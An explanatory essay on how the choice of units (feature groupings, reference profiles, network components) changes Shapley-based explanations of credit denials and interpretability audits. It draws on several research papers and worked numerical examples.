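*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposes a way to find the principal reasons when a model rejects a credit applicant. The method compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. The model gives each a score, the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse. The method then divides the difference between the two scores among the features.

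To do this, it starts from the reference profile, switches the features one at a time to the applicant's values, and records how much the score changes at each switch. The change can depend on the order of the switches, so the method averages over all possible orders. The average for a feature is its Shapley value, and the values of all the features add up exactly to the difference in score. With two features, write D for the rejected applicant's values and A for the reference values. Then

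value of feature 1 = ½[f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + ½[f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]

Shanklin and colleagues use a small example to question this ranking. A short credit history and high utilization (using a large share of one's available credit) raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency (late payments) adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. In half of the possible orders for adding the factors, short history comes before high utilization, so short history adds nothing and high utilization adds 4. TheQuantities are reversed in the other half, so each of these two factors gets an average of 2.

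The bank could also merge history and utilization into a single factor, which would add 4 whatever the order. Shanklin and colleagues don't calculate this case, but the result follows from their numbers.

| Factor | Value when all four are separate | Value when history and utilization are merged |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 for the pair |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 for the pair |
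| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Reasons in a two-reason notice | Delinquency, inquiries | History with utilization, delinquency |

Both columns use the same model, applicant, reference profile and method. Only the grouping differs, and changing it replaces one of the two reasons.

The separate version serves the applicant poorly. Correcting either the history or the utilization would lower the score by 4, more than correcting delinquency or inquiries would. If the utilization figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

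The merged version identifies the right part of the record, but the applicant still can't tell from it what to do. Suppose either problem alone added the full 4, and having both added nothing more. The Shapley values would be the same, 2 each when separate and 4 when merged. But correcting one problem would leave the penalty at 4, whereas in the original example it removes the whole penalty.

Nair and colleagues' own example contains a similar change. They simulated 50,000 credit-card customers, described by 10 features, and explained two rejections twice, once with the separate features and once with five groups of features. For one applicant, credit age and inquiries ranked highest both times. For the other, the separate features with the largest values were the number of accounts recently past due (1.85), the amount past due (1.71) and credit age (1.57), so a notice giving two reasons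 would have mentioned late payment twice and omitted credit age. Grouping the three measures of late payment gave the group a value of 4.48 and moved credit age up to second, with 1.79.

The three separate values for late payment add up to 4.55, not 4.48. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) points out that a group's Shapley value need not equal the sum of its members' values. A bank that wants values for groups therefore has to compute them directly.

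### What the law settles and what it leaves open

Under the law, the whole score is too coarse to count as a reason, and a factor the model never scored can't count as one either. Within those limits, the commentary doesn't require any particular method for choosing reasons. It describes two acceptable methods, both of which pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average for applicants at or just above the passing mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

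Both methods assume that each factor has its own score. This holds for a traditional scorecard, which adds up points, but in the example above, short history and high utilization have no separate scores. The commentary doesn't explain how to divide a joint effect between factors, or when several entries in a credit record count as one factor. A lender might worry that the model never scored anything called "history with utilization". The lender could avoid this problem by naming both entries, but the notice would be longer. A four-reason notice would include all four factors in the example under either grouping, but real credit records have many more than four.

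The law also doesn't specify which approved applicants to use for comparison, and this choice can change the leading reason even when the groups stay fixed. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency and 53 per cent utilization. Delinquency contributed most when they compared the applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. When they instead used approved applicants with more similar payment histories, whose utilization averaged 27 per cent, revolving credit (the applicant's limit, balance and utilization) contributed most.

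Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of the notice narrows the choice of reference. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused instead of approving, which favours a reference close to the approval cutoff. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a reference, but their illustration used a profile with a 1.6 per cent chance of default when the cutoff was 25 per cent. Shanklin and colleagues find considerations on both sides of how to treat joint effects and don't propose a rule.

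### Following the claim or the reader

One candidate rule is to intervene on the unit that the claim names, since testing anything else can't confirm or refute the claim. In the credit case, if a lender cites delinquency, the audit would change the whole delinquency record and leave everything else alone.

The rule is hard to apply to the word "principal". A lender who gives delinquency and inquiries as the principal reasons also implies that nothing else mattered more. To test that, an auditor has to divide the rest of the record into factors, and the notice doesn't specify how. By Shapley value, the implied claim is true if the auditor treats history and utilization, which the notice doesn't mention, as separate factors, and false if the auditor treats them as one.

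Another rule is to use units that the recipient can check or act on. This fits the law's educational aim and often favours fine units. Sudjianto and Burakov observe that a lender can't tell from a large value for revolving credit whether to cite high utilization, a high balance or a low limit. An applicant can look up each of these figures and dispute a wrong one, which is hard to do when the stated reason is only "revolving credit".

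Readers differ, though, and some real causes are beyond any reader's control. Applicants can't change their age or race, so a list of things they can act on would omit the reasons that the law's other aim is meant to expose. A unit that applicants understand may also not be one the model used. Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons in plain words, but according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, ticking a listed reason isn't enough if the lender didn't use that factor. The recipient's needs can therefore guide the wording of a reason and its level of detail, but not where an auditor looks.

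### Making only changes that the model can handle

Madsen and colleagues require a faithful explanation to predict correctly what an intervention will do. Their validity condition also requires that the kind of altered state the intervention produces occurred in training, or that the developers explicitly prepared the model for it. This excludes off-distribution inputs, such as the partly blacked-out photograph that an image classifier labelled "crossword puzzle".

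Their language model, Steerling-8B, learned by restoring hidden tokens in text, so inputs with hidden tokens resemble its training data. For concepts inside the model, the condition limits edits to values within the observed range or values that the developers sampled during training.

Credit models rarely train on records with missing parts, but banks can apply the same idea by testing only combinations of values that a real applicant could have. Utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so Sudjianto and Burakov always change the three together. Changing one alone would create a record that no applicant could have. Nair and colleagues group correlated features for a similar but weaker reason. An applicant with many late accounts and no overdue amount may be possible, but the training data probably contains few such cases, and the model may score them unreliably.

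This rule excludes some units but does not determine which of the rest an auditor should use. For example, training that hides tokens at random, at every rate from none to all, prepares a model for inputs with a missing word or a missing sentence, so both units satisfy the rule.

The rule can also forbid the most revealing test. The earlier classifier learned to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Biographies of female professors exposed its reliance on gender, but a strict auditor would have had to reject them because the training data included none. When two properties always occur together in training, any change that separates them produces an input unlike the training data, but only such a change can show which property the model uses. An auditor can then make the change anyway and separately check how the model responds to equally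 unusual changes that should be irrelevant.

A valid intervention does not guarantee a correct label either. Madsen and colleagues describe a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. An explanation could perfectly predict the effect of changing this variable, and the change could be in distribution for the model, but the label would still leave out gender. For this reason, they list accurate labels as a separate requirement.

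### Criteria for units inside a network

An auditor with access to the network's internals has more units to choose from. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024; final version 2026) compares these units by three properties.

- Granularity: fine units can isolate a single concept, but there are many more of them to search.
- Causal bottleneck: all the information in the model has to pass through some units, such as the full output of a layer. If a tester replaces that output with the one from another input, the result is the same as if the tester had just changed the input. The test can't show which piece of information mattered.
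- Native or learned: native units, such as neurons and attention heads, can't misrepresent the model's computation, but they often have several meanings. Learned units, such as SAE features, are usually easier to interpret but may contain something that the training of the extra tool added.

Mueller and colleagues think the best unit depends on the purpose. To explain a behaviour without a prior theory, they suggest starting with learned directions such as SAE features. To check a theory about a particular variable, they suggest searching for the group of directions that best matches that variable. If the aim is only to find where to edit the model, neurons, heads or even whole layers may be enough.

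These are reasonable starting points, but the evidence behind them has changed. The case for SAE features relied partly on the finding that they gave much smaller circuits than neurons, and a better choice of neurons has since removed most of that advantage. Madsen and colleagues also cite a 2026 result in which randomised autoencoders did as well as trained ones on some tests of causal editing. A rule that recommends one type of unit needs revising whenever such results appear.

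The criteria are also hard to apply when an auditor has two aims. Checking a lender's stated reason tests a theory and calls for a search aimed at that reason, while looking for reasons the lender left out calls for a search with no theory. Mueller and colleagues recount a case in which this difference mattered. Researchers expected a network trained on the board game Othello to represent pieces as black or white. Others later found that it represented them as "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces", swapping the two at every turn. A search for only the colours could have missed this representation.

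### Testing at several nested units

An auditor can test a large unit, then its parts, and report where the verdict changes, instead of choosing one unit. For example, comparing Nair and colleagues' two sets of results shows that the grouping affects the leading reasons for the second applicant but not for the first.

A change of verdict between levels is informative because it reflects how the parts combine. The table compares four pairs, two from Shanklin and colleagues' example and two from the loan formula used earlier. Removing a factor means resetting it to its reference value. The numbers in the first two rows are changes in the log-odds of default, and the rest are changes in the loan rating.

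| Pair | Remove only the first | Remove only the second | Remove both | How the parts combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history, high utilization | −4 | −4 | −4 | They matter only together |
| Delinquency, inquiries | −3 | −2.5 | −5.5 | They act independently |
| Two sentences about the job | 0 | 0 | −4 | Either is enough |
| Salary, debt | −5 | +5 | 0 | They cancel out |

No single column shows how the parts combine. Removing both parts has the same effect in the first and third rows, but an applicant in the first case needs to fix only one problem, while an applicant in the third has to fix both. The Shapley values did not capture this difference, since they were 2 for each factor in both cases.

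Larger groups are harder to interpret. Sudjianto and Burakov study a related quantity, how much information each part of a record adds about the risk of default once the rest is known. They show that the sum of these amounts can be larger or smaller than the information in the whole record. With several parts, overlap and interaction can occur together, so we can't tell which are present from the difference alone.

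Someone also has to choose the nesting. Ten features can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and a bad choice hides the patterns the auditor is looking for. Pairing each job sentence with the salary or the debt did this in the loan formula. Units inside a network may not nest at all. Neurons are parts of a layer, but neurons and SAE features overlap, so neither is a part of the other.

Computation is a smaller obstacle for credit models than for networks. Nair and colleagues' method needs 2^K runs of the model for K features, so ten features take 1,024 runs and five groups take 32. They consider about 20 features feasible, which takes roughly a million runs. A language model's input can have thousands of tokens, so an auditor has to start with large units and divide only those that show an effect or might contain effects that cancel out.

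### Which rules serve an auditor best

Matching the unit to the explanation's claim is least useful for catching a hidden reason, because a lender that conceals a reason makes no claim about it. The auditor needs a separate list of reasons that would matter if they were true, such as age or gender, and should change all the signs of each reason together before testing smaller parts. Starting with a large unit guards against redundancy, and dividing it afterwards guards against missing a small cause inside a large region, as happened with the identification codes on scanned documents. An auditor can also plant a known cause in some test cases and check whether the chosen units reveal it. If they don't, finding no effect in other cases is only weak evidence that no hidden reason is present.

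Comparing two models requires units that both share, which usually means units in the input, because a neuron in one lender's model has no counterpart in another's. Even input features may differ, since one lender may record utilization while another records only balances and limits. The comparison then needs a broader unit such as "revolving credit", even though that is too coarse for the applicant. Madsen and colleagues partly solve this problem for internal units. Models trained by their method share a library of concepts, so the same concept can serve as a unit in each, but the method doesn't help with models trained in other ways. Tests that hide words also favour models trained on text with hidden words, so a difference in scores between two models may reflect their training rather than the quality of their explanations.

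Whether an audit avoids a flattering unit depends mostly on who chooses the unit. A lender can keep a reason off a notice by grouping features or by splitting them. Suppose the lender in Shanklin and colleagues' example recorded delinquency as three separate features that each added 1. Delinquency would drop from first place to below inquiries, history and utilization, although the applicant's record and score were unchanged. The lender could defend this under several of the rules because it writes the claim, decides what the model trains on and therefore which changes are familiar, and can describe its aim to suit the unit it prefers.

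A rule based on the recipient leaves less room for this, because the applicant's interests don't depend on the lender's. Nested testing leaves even less, provided the auditor picks the levels before seeing any results and publishes the results for all of them. The lender then can't hide a reversal, though it can still dispute the auditor's grouping.

The rules therefore work better as successive steps than as alternatives. The auditor takes the first unit to test from the claim, and others from their own list of possible hidden reasons. The validity condition shows which results need an extra check for strangeness. Mueller and colleagues' criteria help if the auditor then looks inside the network, and the recipient's needs determine how much detail the report should contain. The auditor still has to use judgement to decide which hidden reasons are worth looking for.

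In the credit example, an auditor who followed them would not have to decide whether history and utilization are one factor or two. The auditor could report that delinquency and inquiries rank highest when the four factors are separate, that history and utilization together rank above both, and that correcting either history or utilization would remove the entire 4 points.
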